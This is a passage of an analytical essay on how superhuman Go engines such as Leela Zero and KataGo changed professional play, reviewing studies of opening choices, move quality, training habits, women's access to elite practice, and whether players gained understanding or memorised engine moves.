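Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, counted more carefully, recording the first eight alternating moves in each corner of professional games from 2003 to 2021. The sequence that became the most popular after engines arrived rose from a share of practically zero before 2017 to 18.7 per cent shortly afterwards. The old favourites quickly fell out of use. The highest-ranked tenth of players took up the new favourite more than the lowest-ranked tenth did, so the change did not come mainly from weaker professionals looking for a shortcut.

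Engines brought some old moves back into use. Shusaku's kosumi, a quiet diagonal move named after a nineteenth-century Japanese master, is sixth on the 2019 list. Modern players had generally preferred a looser move in the same position, and a forum member explains that the kosumi was returning to favour because engines tend to choose it. The list shows less sign of Move 37's influence. It includes a shoulder hit, played about once every 35 games, but this one is against a pair of stones enclosing a corner, whereas AlphaGo's was against a stone on the side.

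Changes after the opening are much harder to count. In the forum thread *how has NN go engines changed way the top people play*, a strong amateur called xela suggested that engines had encouraged players to give up threatened stones more readily and play elsewhere, and to make forcing moves (moves the opponent has to answer) earlier. Another amateur, Robert Jasiek, objected that the right time for a forcing move varies too much for any such rule. Xela also thought that some of these trends had begun in the 1990s and that the late endgame had hardly changed. These are amateurs' impressions of professional play, but they are a reason to be cautious about crediting engines with every difference between old and new games.

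### Training with KataGo

Michelle Kim describes Shin Jin-seo's training in her MIT Technology Review feature. Each morning he opens KataGo, which marks its recommended move with a blue spot on his computer screen. He moves the stones around and tries to work out why the engine chose that point. Before a match he spends most of his waking hours doing this, and he compares it to an ascetic practice. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, he spends more than ten hours a day with engines, and professionals in general spend several hours a day playing against them and using them to analyze games.

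Shin, whom fans call "Shintelligence", told Michelle Kim that his game has changed a lot because he has to follow the engine's directions to some extent. In a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, 37.5 per cent of his moves matched an engine's first choice, against an average of 28.5 per cent for all players. In a game of about 216 moves, counting both players, as in Shin, Kim and Kim's collection of Korean professional games, Shin would match the engine on about 40 of his own moves, compared with about 31 for an average player.

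That is a clear difference, but it is smaller than the nickname suggests, since more than 60 per cent of Shin's moves differ from the engine's first choice. Studying with engines also can't explain all of it. The best player in the world would find more of the best moves than other professionals even without engines, and some matches are forced moves that any professional would play. The match rate is also a crude measure of quality because, as Shin, Kim and Kim point out, it treats all moves that differ from the engine's choice alike, whether they barely weaken the player's position or lose the game.

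Players who had learned Go before engines first had to unlearn old habits. Kim Chae-young learned the game from her father, also a professional. She told Michelle Kim that she had needed time "to abandon everything I had learned before", because the intuition she had built up over the years turned out to be wrong. The commentator Park Jeong-sang says that across the profession, nobody now plays some of the moves that used to be common sense, and techniques that did not exist before are popular.

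"Everything" is probably too strong. Baker and Fan noted that AlphaGo usually followed the modern joseki, and AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of them on its own. But the parts that did change, such as the finishing exchanges of the 3-3 invasion, were ones professionals play without thinking. A player cannot replace such a habit just by reading that it is mistaken, so Kim's long retraining is believable even if much of the old knowledge survived.

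This preparation also changed how players spend their time during games. Choi, Kang and colleagues found that after 2017 professionals spent less time on the standard corner patterns and more on the later stages, where they cannot prepare positions in advance.

### Did engines open elite training to women?

Nam Chi-hyung, the professor of Go, argues that engines have helped women in particular. For decades, she told Michelle Kim, serious training meant studying under top male players, and the most competitive practice took place in male circles that women struggled to enter. Now women can study with the same engines as men. But men train with KataGo too, so it can help women catch up only if it replaces training that was harder for them to get than for men.

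There is good evidence that women were excluded, though the internet had begun to reduce this before engines did. In 2016, Sixth Tone, an online magazine about China, reported that most matches there were divided by gender, which left the best women without opponents who could challenge them. Yu Zhiying, one of those women, found stronger opponents online at night, usually men. She had played about 7,000 online games with professionals since 2010.

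Michelle Kim gives two examples of women who have risen in the engine era. The first is Choi Jeong, who in 2022 became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament open to both sexes, the Samsung Cup, where she lost 2–0 to Shin Jin-seo. But Choi is a poor example of a player whom the old system shut out. *Choi Jeong, New History in Women's Baduk* (Ryu, 2022) reports that as a child she studied under Yoo Chang-hyuk, one of Korea's leading male professionals. In 2011 she won eight games in a row in an event that matched women against male professionals over 45, according to Go Magic's *Choi Jeong*. Engines may have helped her go on to reach a world final, but she was already on her way up. Two years after that final, she was still the only woman to have reached one, according to Asia Economy's *The Era of Rivalry in Korean Women's Go* (2024).

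The second example is Kim Chae-young, who, Michelle Kim writes, made headlines in 2024 by winning the Korean league's post-season play-offs as the only woman in the tournament. The league is a team competition, however, and Go4Go lists only two post-season games for her, both in the semi-final: a loss to Dang Yifei on 10 May and a notable win over Park Minkyu, a male 9-dan, on 12 May. It lists no game of hers in the final.

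Kim herself describes a different benefit. Top male players used to seem invincible to her, and she could not judge how strong they were. When she went through their games with an engine, she saw that they made mistakes. "AI broke the psychological barrier," she told Michelle Kim. Reviewing games this way could also help other players who have had little contact with top players.

The success of two players does not show that women in general have gained on men. Testing that would require comparing men's and women's ratings before and after engines became available. Ratings can show how one group has done relative to the other, although they cannot show whether everyone has improved.

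The best evidence of a general effect comes from pupils, not professionals. Bao, Huang and Lin studied a Go school in China that replaced a random subset of its human teachers with an AI teacher, shown on screen as a cartoon character. Pupils played and reviewed a tournament game twice a week. Boys had been playing significantly better than girls. With the AI teacher, both improved faster than pupils who had only human teachers. The girls improved most, and after five months they were about level with the boys. Recordings of the lessons showed that the human teachers had displayed more positive emotion towards boys, while the AI teacher's manner did not depend on the pupil's sex. The experiment supports the idea that girls can gain more than boys when software replaces a biased teacher. Professional women had a different problem, a shortage of strong opponents and study partners. KataGo solves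 only part of it, since they still have to play the best men to get practice against them.

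## Did professionals' moves get better?

Professionals have played better moves since they began training with engines, at least over roughly the first hundred moves of a game. The evidence comes from two research teams that used engines to grade moves from several decades of professional games.

Both teams graded a move by how far its win rate fell below that of the engine's best move. If the best move would give a player a win rate of 52 per cent and the player's own choice gives 49.5 per cent, the loss is 2.5 percentage points. A player who always chose the engine's best move would have a loss of zero.

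### AlphaGo's records and Leela Zero

Professionals could study AlphaGo's games from March 2016, but Leela Zero did not appear until 25 October 2017. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this gap to test whether players could learn from AlphaGo's moves alone. If they could, they should have improved before Leela Zero came out. If they also needed Leela Zero's win rates and expected continuations, which the paper calls the program's reasoning, they should have improved only afterwards.

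The researchers collected results from 30,995 games among 357 Korean professionals and had Leela Zero choose a move at each of 1.36 million decisions from January 2014 to March 2020. Compared with Leela Zero's choice, the average human move lowered the player's chance of winning by 3.52 percentage points, and the median move lowered it by 1.68. A minority of serious mistakes raised the average.

Players lose little by their moves at the start of a game, most between their 31st and 60th moves, and less again towards the end. The 2020 preprint of the study suggests why. Early stones are far apart and hardly affect one another. Groups of stones then come into contact, and a player has to attack, defend and count territory at once. Late in the game, few sensible moves are left.

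While players had only AlphaGo's game records, the quality of their moves barely changed. After Leela Zero's release, it improved markedly over each player's first 50 moves (roughly the first 100 moves of the game), but not at all between a player's 51st and 140th moves.

Something else could have changed in Korean Go in late 2017, so Shin, Kim and Kim looked for professionals without access to Go engines. South Korea requires young men to serve 18 to 24 months in the military. Players in service could enter at most one tournament a month and lacked the time and computers to study with an engine. The researchers compared servicemen who had been without access for at least six months with the other professionals. The players with access improved after Leela Zero's release, while the servicemen's play stayed about the same.

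The preprint found that after Leela Zero's release, players with access reduced the loss from their early moves by 0.278 points more than the servicemen did. In the earlier period, when AlphaGo's records were the only new material, the difference was 0.076 points and not statistically significant. The margin of error on that smaller figure is about 0.26 points either way, so it doesn't rule out a benefit as large as 0.278. The flat trend among the many players who were not in the military is better evidence that the records helped little.

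Military service might also have affected play for reasons unrelated to engines. To check, the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and found no significant effect on the quality of their moves. The margin of error was again wide, at about 0.18 points, so they could have missed a modest effect.

The study makes a good case that having an engine at home helped players more than having AlphaGo's game records. It is less convincing that players improved because they could see the engine's reasoning. Leela Zero also let professionals check every move of their own games and practise against a superhuman opponent whenever they liked. Players with access got all of these benefits at once, and any of them could have produced the improvement.

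### Openings since 1950

Six years of games cannot show whether professionals had already been improving for decades. Two of the same researchers, Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim, studied a much longer record with Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. They included only the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, because their earlier work had found most of the learning there.

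Their Decision Quality Index (DQI) is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which a move lowers the win rate. The move in the example above, which lowers the win rate from a possible 52 per cent to 49.5, has a DQI of 97.5. A move that KataGo rates as highly as its own choice has a DQI of 100.

For each year, the researchers took every player's median DQI and estimated the effect of the year itself, after allowing for who was playing. This keeps the trend from just reflecting the arrival of more talented players. The estimates are nearly flat from 1950 to 2016, although the researchers had expected gradual progress. The main exception is a slight rise and fall in the quality of the first ten moves during the 1980s. After 2016 and 2017, the estimates climb steeply.

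Professionals kept inventing joseki and discarding old ones throughout the 66-year flat stretch. By KataGo's standards, though, the new openings were on the whole about as good as the ones they replaced.

The researchers also measured whether players were trying new things. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database had begun with. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a higher index means the game departed from earlier games sooner. If a game follows a known sequence for nine moves and departs from it on the tenth, its Novelty Index is 50.

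This index should fall over time, because every game adds a sequence to the record and leaves fewer new ones to find. It fell for decades, then rose sharply after superhuman engines arrived. Players were departing from recorded sequences earlier in the game, but they could all have been choosing the same new moves, so the rise does not show that play became more varied.

To connect novelty with quality, the researchers ran a regression on all 5.8 million moves. It compares moves at the same point in the game and allows for differences between players. Three numbers matter:

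- After superhuman engines arrived, an ordinary move had a DQI 0.598 points higher than before.
- Before they arrived, the first new move of a game had a DQI 0.608 points lower than an ordinary move.
- New moves improved by 0.515 points more than ordinary moves did.

Adding these up gives the following scores, measured from an ordinary move in the years before the engines.

| | Before engines | After engines | Improvement |
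|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| First new move of the game | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |

Before AlphaGo, a professional's move that departed from earlier games lost about 0.6 points more than an ordinary move. Afterwards, it lost only about 0.1 points more. Professionals had become much better at choosing when and how to make such moves.

The paper's title goes further and suggests that novelty improved their decisions. The regression gives this little support. Each game has only one first new move among the 60, so these moves account for only about 3 per cent of the total improvement, even though each improved nearly twice as much as an ordinary move. A good new move early in the game might also have led to better moves later, but the regression doesn't measure that. The paper leaves open whether more novelty caused better decisions. It also tests the memorisation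 hypothesis in several ways and concludes that memorised moves cannot explain the whole improvement.

### The first 30 moves in detail

The second team, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), focused on the opening. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, they used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. The computation took about three months. They divided the games at February 2017, the date of Leela's deep-learning update.

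Before February 2017, the average opening move lost 2.47 percentage points of win probability. Afterwards it lost 0.756 points less, a reduction of 30.5 per cent. This is an average over almost three years in which players kept improving. Choi and colleagues also fitted a trend to each period. Players improved by only 0.007 points per quarter before February 2017, and by a further 0.116 points per quarter afterwards. By the end of 2019, the trend implies a gain of about 1.3 points per move, or roughly half the original loss.

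#### Mistakes

Choi and colleagues counted an error whenever a player's win rate fell by at least 10 points from one of their moves to the next. These errors fell by about a third, from roughly one in every six openings a player played to one in every nine. The largest single drop in a player's win rate during an opening also shrank, by 1.43 points or 21.9 per cent.

The paper's figures imply that most of the gain came from small improvements spread over many moves, although the paper attributes it mainly to players making fewer and smaller mistakes of this kind. A gain of 0.756 points on each of a player's 15 moves adds up to about 11 points, and a reduction of 1.43 points in the worst drop could account for only about an eighth of that.

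According to the introduction of the paper's 2021 draft, players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game and their worst mistake shrank by 4 to 7 points. The regression tables in the same draft show reductions of only 0.055 errors and 1.43 points. The published version keeps the table results and drops the larger numbers. The main estimate, 0.756 points, is the same in both versions.

#### Age and winning

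Both younger and older players improved, but younger players improved more. Choi and colleagues split the professionals at the median age, which was about 27 when Leela's update came out. The younger half improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than the older half, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. When they used three age groups, the youngest third improved most, followed by the middle third.

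The researchers expected this result because younger people tend to be more willing to trust software and better at using it. The result could also reflect differences in how much time players of different ages spend studying. Nobody recorded how many hours each professional spent with an engine, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

The younger players also began to win more often. They won 53.1 per cent of their games against older opponents in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for rank and other differences, the estimated increase after engines arrived was 2.4 percentage points in the published paper and 2.96 in the 2021 draft, which used a different statistical model.

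In the published analysis, better opening moves account for about 19 per cent of those extra wins. Younger players may have won the rest because they also improved later in the game, or because their older opponents declined with age.

#### Weaker and stronger professionals

The published paper, unlike the draft, compares players by skill. The top tenth reduced the error in their opening moves by up to 44.8 per cent, and the bottom two tenths by up to 49.3 per cent. Professionals at every level therefore improved a great deal, and the weaker ones caught up slightly.

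Lee Sedol thinks that engines have widened the gap between players, while Michelle Kim reports that they have narrowed it. These results suggest that Kim is right about the opening, though only by a small margin. They cover only 30 moves, so Lee could still be right about the rest of the game.

#### Later moves

Choi and colleagues also extended their analysis beyond move 30, 30 moves at a time. Their averages always start from move 1, which makes it hard to see what happened in each stretch, but the results for each stretch can be calculated from the averages in the 2021 draft. The table shows how much more the younger half improved than the older half, in percentage points per move.

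| Moves of the game | Extra improvement by younger players |
|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0.21 |
| 31–60 | 0.16 |
| 61–90 | 0.14 |
| 91–120 | 0.12 |
| 121–150 | 0.03 |

The younger players' advantage shrinks slowly until about move 120 and then almost disappears. This fits fairly well with the Korean study, which found improvement over roughly the first 100 moves and none after that. The later rows are less certain because some games had already ended. Over moves 1 to 180, the difference between the age groups is no longer statistically significant in the draft.

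*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit. In positions where either side could still win, human players make more and more errors through the late middle game. Engines' error rate seems to stay low throughout.

### How much is 0.6 of a point worth?

The three studies measured different parts of the game and used different comparisons, so their estimates should not match exactly.

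| Study | Games | Part of the game | Judge | Improvement per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin, Kim and Kim | Korean professionals, 2014–2020 | Each player's first 50 moves | Leela Zero | 0.278 points more than players in military service |
| *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence* | Professionals, 1950–2021 | First 60 moves of the game | KataGo | 0.598 points for ordinary moves |
| Choi and colleagues | Major professional games, 2015–2019 | First 30 moves of the game | Leela Zero | 0.756 points |

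An improvement of about 0.6 percentage points per move adds up over a game. If only one of two equally strong players improved by that much on each of 30 moves, that player's win rate by move 60 would be about 68 per cent instead of 50. In reality, both players have improved, so on average neither is more likely to win than before.

Even if only one player had improved, that player would win far fewer than 18 more games in 100. An engine's win rate assumes that engines play out the rest of the game, but people go on to make many more mistakes. In the Korean games, the average move lost 3.52 points and each player made about 108 moves, so a small lead at move 60 can easily pass to the opponent.

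Choi and colleagues found that a player whose opening moves were one point better on average built an advantage of 15 points of win rate by move 30, but won only about 2.6 more games in 100. At that rate, the average improvement of 0.756 points would add about two wins in 100 games against an opponent who had not improved.

Professionals have therefore closed much of the gap between their opening moves and the engine's, but those moves decide fewer games than the engine's win rates suggest. The claim that professionals became more skilled holds for the early part of the game. A 30 per cent reduction in the win probability lost through opening moves, as estimated by the engine, does not mean a 30 per cent increase in overall strength.

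### The misread graph

Karlsson claimed that the weakest professionals now outplay the strongest of the past, but has since withdrawn the claim. It came from a graph in Choi and colleagues' paper that shows the average quality of professionals' opening moves week by week. A smooth line runs through the weekly averages, with a narrow shaded band around it. Karlsson mistook the band for the range from the weakest professional to the strongest. When the line rose, the whole band rose above its old position, so it looked as if everyone had overtaken the former champions.

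The band shows how uncertain the researchers are about the average. With nearly 200 individual performances a week, they can estimate a weekly average to within about 0.15 points. Individual performances vary far more, with a standard deviation of 1.07 points, so the two periods still overlap a great deal. If performances roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen opening from after February 2017 would be better than one from before it about seven times in ten.

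Karlsson's claim is closer to the truth if limited to the opening. In Choi and colleagues' data, a professional ranked 500 places lower lost only about 0.4 points more per opening move, which is less than the average improvement since 2017. Many middling professionals probably open more accurately now than the champions of 2015 did.

They would probably still lose to those champions. Two extra wins in 100 would not make up for the gap in skill between an average professional and a world champion, who can outplay a weaker opponent in the fighting that follows.

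### Were engines the cause?

Professionals' openings hardly improved for 66 years and then improved quickly once superhuman engines became available, which suggests that the engines helped. But the improvement is harder to interpret because engines graded all the moves in these studies and almost every professional gained access to engines at about the same time.

#### An engine as the judge

A player who has spent years with Leela Zero may come to prefer the moves it rates highly. Leela Zero would then rate that player's moves better, even where the choice makes no real difference to who wins, so some of the measured improvement could reflect a change in preference rather than stronger play.

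The improvement in professionals' grades is probably not entirely due to copying the engines' mistaken preferences. In a preprint, Shin, Kim and Kim compared the two sides in each game and found that the winners' moves lost 3.43 points on average and the losers' moves 3.88. Choi and colleagues likewise found that players with better grades in the opening won more often. The grades therefore measure something that helps people beat other people. Grading with KataGo also showed an improvement, so the result does not depend on one program, although both engines use AlphaGo's methods and might share some of its mistaken preferences.

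Measuring moves by win rate creates a different problem for the later part of the game, because the same mistake lowers the win rate more when the game is close. If better openings now lead to closer games, a middle-game mistake will reduce the win rate more than it used to. Players could therefore have become somewhat better at the middle game without the Korean study detecting it. Grading moves in points of territory would help to settle this, but all three studies used win rates.

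#### No group without engines

The ideal experiment would have given engines to some professionals and kept them from others. Nobody ran it, and the engines were free to anyone with a suitable computer, so the researchers had to look for players who probably used engines less.

Military service provides the clearest comparison, but it covers few players, and those players also entered fewer tournaments. Choi and colleagues also compared younger players with older ones, and players in China and South Korea with players in Japan, where the researchers thought interest in engines was lower. In the 2021 draft, Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points per move more than Japanese players. Older players and Japanese players used engines too, so these comparisons will understate the effect of engines if the groups were otherwise alike.

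The groups also differ in other ways, since young professionals are still developing and each country has its own training system. However, the gaps between the groups were not growing before 2017, so these differences could explain the later growth only if they began to widen the gaps around that time.

Choi and colleagues date the change to February 2017, but the quarterly estimates in their draft also fit the arrival of Leela Zero better. Over the last three quarters of 2017, the younger players' extra improvement averaged about 0.12 points per move. In 2018, after Leela Zero's release, it averaged about 0.29. The extra improvement of Chinese and Korean players over Japanese players rose similarly, from about 0.09 to 0.30.

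The moves players chose also suggest that engines influenced their play. After 2017, professionals were more likely to play the move that Leela Zero ranked first. The younger players' lead over the older ones was largest for matches with that first choice and smaller when the researchers counted any of the top three or top five moves. If players had merely become more careful, they would have had no obvious reason to favour the engine's exact first choice.

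#### A change that began before AlphaGo

Cerioli and colleagues give a reason not to credit engines with every change. They measured "strategic tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is higher when more groups and disputed areas depend on one another, and when those connections are stronger. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point on the board, then placed extra stones at random and recorded which groups and areas changed together.

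Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals therefore began leaving more of the board unresolved about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

According to the paper, the rise began soon after early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone appeared. Those programs were probably too weak to teach professionals much. Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professionals' moves after the release of a 2015 version of Crazy Stone.

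Greater tension also does not imply better play. Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games because beginners start fights they cannot resolve. The early rise in tension is therefore compatible with the flat DQI over the same years. Professionals' style was already changing, but their moves did not measurably improve until they had superhuman engines.

#### Games played online

The pandemic moved some professional games online in 2020 and 2021, which made it easier to consult an engine in secret. Shin, Kim and Kim report in their preprint that at least one professional did so in a tournament. The long study of games since 1950 includes those two years, so Karlsson is probably wrong that all its games were played in person. Cheating may have slightly raised the last part of the study's curve.

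Online play during the pandemic cannot explain the improvement as a whole. Professionals were already playing better openings in Choi and colleagues' data, which end in December 2019, and in the Korean data, which end in March 2020, before the pandemic could have moved many games online.

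## Did players gain understanding or memorise openings?

Professionals could have earned better grades for their moves by copying what an engine showed them, without understanding it. According to the memorisation hypothesis, this is all that happened. Players could have learned whole opening sequences, or the best move for each position likely to come up.

### Five tests of memorisation

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, which graded professional games played since 1950, tested the hypothesis in five ways.

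They first removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total. If players had improved only by memorising the best moves, the other 60 per cent should have been no better than in earlier decades. Those moves improved too, and their rise in quality after 2016 looks much like the rise for all moves.

The researchers next looked at moves 21 to 60. Before move 10, more than half of games have reached a position that is not in the historical record, and 99 per cent have by move 21. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have memorised the best move for a new position, so memorisation should improve only the first 20 moves. They divided the 60 moves into groups of ten and found gains in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20. They also graded moves 51 to 60 but do not claim a gain there.

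They also examined what players do when an opponent stops following the engine. While both players choose KataGo's top moves, they may be reciting a sequence they have learned, but when the opponent plays something else, the player has to find a reply. These replies have improved since the engines arrived, so memorisation can't explain all of the improvement in play.

The other two tests concern novelty. After engines arrived, games began to diverge from previously recorded games at an earlier move, but players might have taken those new moves from an engine. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only new moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. These also began to appear earlier in the game, which should not have happened if players were only memorising engine moves.

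Finally, the researchers had an engine play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the record, dating them just before superhuman engines appeared. An opening that a player had copied from an engine would then probably be in the record already and no longer count as new. If copying explained the rise in novelty, the rise should have shrunk, but it hardly changed.

The researchers conclude that memorisation cannot be the only explanation for the improvement. They do not estimate how much of it memorisation does explain.

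### How Go players memorise

The most detailed objection to these tests is a blog post, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. Its author is a competitive player, very probably the Go teacher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, who has summarised the same argument elsewhere. The critic accepts that the DQI measures roughly what it should, but disputes what counts as a new position.

In chess, the whole board matters to the next move, so an opponent's new move can leave a player with no memorised reply. Go players learn joseki one corner at a time. Early in the game the corners have little effect on one another, so a player can play a memorised joseki in one corner whatever has happened in the other three. The critic cites a practice game that departed from a database of 80,000 games at move 7. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for the local position. The critic expects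 to make only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game.

Two players can easily produce a board that nobody has seen, even if they play memorised joseki in every corner. If a player knows 20 joseki and can use any of them in any corner, the four corners allow 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, even before counting the different orders in which the players could reach them. The researchers' record holds only about 98,000 games.

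The critic's other objection is that the engine's first choice is rarely the only good move. Early in the game, an engine almost always rates more than ten moves about equally, and professionals know many of them. A player called pwaldron similarly notes in the forum thread *Are pros being underestimated?* that KataGo often rates several plausible moves within a point of one another. A player can therefore depart from KataGo's first choice and still be playing a move they learned from KataGo.

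### How much of the evidence survives

The test that removed KataGo's first choices may still have included memorised engine moves, because professionals also trained with Leela Zero and other versions of KataGo, whose first choices may differ. A memorised Leela Zero move could easily count as a move that "differs from the engine".

Another problem with this test, which the critic does not mention, is that memorisation changes which mistakes remain in the sample. Suppose players used to miss the best move in ten positions, losing one percentage point of win rate in five of them and five points in the other five, for an average loss of three points. If they memorise the best move in three of the five-point positions and change nothing else, those three moves drop out of the sample because they now match the engine. The average loss over the remaining seven is about 2.1 points, although players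 have not improved in any of them. The median, which the researchers used, falls as well. If players had mostly memorised moves in the one-point positions, the average loss would rise instead, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing which positions they learned.

Replies to a deviation test understanding only if the deviation leads to an unfamiliar position, and the test does not ensure that it does. In the researchers' own example, Black and White each take a corner, Black takes a third although the engine preferred another move, and White takes the fourth. All four stones are on star points, which is a standard opening, so White can take the last corner without any fresh thought.

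The two novelty tests can detect a player who copies an engine's entire opening, but not one who copies a joseki and combines it with different play elsewhere. The 600,000 added moves amount to 10,000 openings of 60 moves each. Even if all of these were different, they would cover only about 6 per cent of the 160,000 combinations in the example above. A burst of novelty would also not be surprising if professionals had replaced one set of memorised joseki with another, and it should fade as the new combinations fill the record. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes something similar: measured against four centuries of recorded games, superhuman engines disrupted openings only modestly and briefly.

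The gain in moves 21 to 50 is the best of the five results, though it is weaker than the researchers thought. Players have to choose among the joseki they know, and a good choice depends on the stones in the neighbouring corners. By moves 41 to 50, the local sequences have often begun to meet. Even by the critic's count, five to ten of a player's first 30 moves are real decisions. But the grades combine those decisions with the memorised moves, and either could account for the gain.

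Together, the tests rule out the idea that professionals improved only by reciting whole-board sequences or only by copying first choices, but the improvement could still have come mostly from local memorisation.

*Matilda* (2026) presents a system that predicts which move a human will play by combining a network that imitates people with the results of a KataGo search. The search improved predictions for professionals but not for amateurs, presumably because professionals read further ahead. If professionals now just replayed engine moves, the search should help more with games from 2025 than with games from 2014 and 2015. It helped about equally, which the researchers take as a sign that memorised engine moves don't explain the better predictions for professionals. However, their imitation network takes the period of the game into account, so it may already predict the joseki that players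 of 2025 have memorised. The search would then add nothing in those positions.

### Does the improvement end at move 60?

The critic's strongest claim is that players improved only in the first 60 moves, before the part of the game that usually decides the result. If true, this would suggest that players can't turn what they copied into better play of their own.

The researchers did not look beyond move 60, however. In the earlier study of Korean professionals, Shin and colleagues found gains over each player's first 50 moves, which take the game to about move 100.

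The study counts each player's moves separately, which also explains a result that puzzled the critic. The Korean professionals' worst grades fall between moves 30 and 60, which the critic finds surprisingly early and blames on the use of win rates. But those are roughly moves 60 to 120 in the numbering of the whole game, where the critic expects the hard decisions to be.

The draft by Choi and colleagues, which counts both players' moves, also supports this, since the younger professionals' extra improvement lasted until about move 120. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence* counts moves the same way but reports gains only up to move 50. The studies used different engines and different sets of games, which may be why they disagree. On balance, the improvement probably continues past move 60 and fades around move 100 to 120.

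Joseki alone can't explain better moves at that stage, since the corners are mostly settled by then. Players may have memorised common follow-ups, such as how to invade a familiar framework, or better openings may have left them with easier positions. The second explanation looks doubtful, because Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals' positions have become more entangled since 2016.

The critic's argument still has force if the limit is raised from 60 moves to about 120. An average professional game lasts a little over 200 moves, so nobody has measured an improvement in roughly the second half of a game.

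*PGD* (Gao, 2022), a collection of 98,043 professional games graded by KataGo, provides further evidence that players copy AI mostly in the opening. After 2016, the rate at which professionals' moves matched KataGo's rose sharply for the first 50 moves and much less for later moves. Gao attributes this difference to later moves being difficult to imitate.

### Win rates and points

Most of these studies grade a move by its effect on the win rate, but the critic points out that the same mistake can have very different effects. On an empty board, the critic's engine gives White a win rate of 44 per cent with a komi of 6.5 and 60 per cent with a komi of 7.5, so a single point changes the win rate by 16 percentage points.

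The table shows how much a one-point mistake would lower the win rate at different leads if that rate followed a bell curve fitted to those two figures. It is only an illustration, since the curve changes during the game.

| Lead before the mistake | Win rate before | Win rate after | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 34% | 16 |
| 3 points | 89% | 79% | 10 |
| 5 points | 98% | 95% | 3 |
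| 10 points | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

Better openings have probably made games closer at a given stage than they used to be, which would undermine the critic's assumption that moves from the same stage can be safely compared. Suppose the typical lead at move 150 used to be five points and is now three. Players who made the same one-point mistakes as before would appear to lose about three times as much. If their grades stayed level, they would have improved a good deal.

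So the critic's remark about win rates weakens the critic's own conclusion that late play has stood still.

Shin and colleagues used Leela Zero for their Korean games, which adds to the doubt. Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, explain that Leela Zero is poorly suited to grading human games because its win rate swings widely when the score is close and it can't adjust to different values of komi. It was trained with a komi of 7.5, whereas Korean professionals normally play with 6.5, so in a close endgame it could show the wrong player winning. This error affects games from both before and after 2017, so it would not create a false trend, but it could make a real one harder to see.

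#### The opening gain in points

Win rates can also make the improvement in the opening look larger than it is. An ordinary move among the first 60 improved by about 0.6 percentage points, which adds up to 18 percentage points over a player's 30 moves. At the critic's rate of 16 percentage points for each point of score, this is worth 1.1 points on the board. In Gao's table of komi values, raising komi from 6.5 to 7.5 lowers KataGo's estimate of Black's win rate from 48 to 39 per cent. At that rate of 9 percentage points for each point of score, the gain is worth 2 points.

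Professionals therefore seem to have gained one or two points from their work on the first 60 moves. Even a gain that small matters among professionals. In Gao's data, Black won 50.4 per cent of games with a komi of 6.5 and 46.9 per cent with a komi of 7.5, although the two groups of games come from different countries and periods. The gain would hardly matter to most amateurs. In the forum thread, pwaldron would happily give up a point or two for a comfortable position, expecting to lose 50 points in the middle game anyway.

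#### Points lost later in the game

A better test of late play would compare how many points professionals lost after move 60 in games from before and after engines arrived. No published study appears to have done this, though two come close.

Gao measured both points and win rates, and found that the average loss per move fell quickly on both measures after AlphaGo. The averages cover whole games, so some of the fall comes from the opening. But a two-point gain in the opening, spread over each player's roughly 108 moves, would lower the average by less than 0.02 points per move. If the fall is easy to see on a graph, players probably improved later in the game too. This is only a hint, because the average also depends on who was playing each year and how early losing players resigned.

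Cerioli and colleagues counted errors by move number, defining an error as a move that loses more than three points. Their results show that points can also mislead. In a simple count, tournament engines of mixed strength made errors on 21 per cent of their moves and human professionals on 5 per cent. An engine far ahead gives up points to make its win safer, and one far behind often plays hopeless invasions instead of resigning. When the researchers counted only moves before either side's win rate first passed 90 per cent, the error rate was 2.1 per cent for the engines and 4.4 per cent for the professionals.

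Professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves. They made them on about 5 to 10 per cent of moves between 80 and 150, and on nearly 15 per cent between 170 and 190. Tiredness and time pressure may explain part of the rise. The critic is clearly right that the most serious mistakes come late, where players have much more to gain than in the opening.

All the human games in this count date from 2016 or later. The same researchers used games from 2000 to 2015 for other measurements. Counting the errors in those games too would show directly whether late play has improved.

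### Why engine moves are hard to learn from

Shin and colleagues suggest that the middle game may be too complex, and too varied from game to game, for players to discover new principles. That would fit Nam Chi-hyung's view that professionals have not yet found the general principles behind engine moves.

KataGo's output shows players what to play and how much the alternatives would lose, but not why. The win rate comes from a search through hundreds or thousands of positions, and there may be no single line of play that a teacher could point to as the reason.

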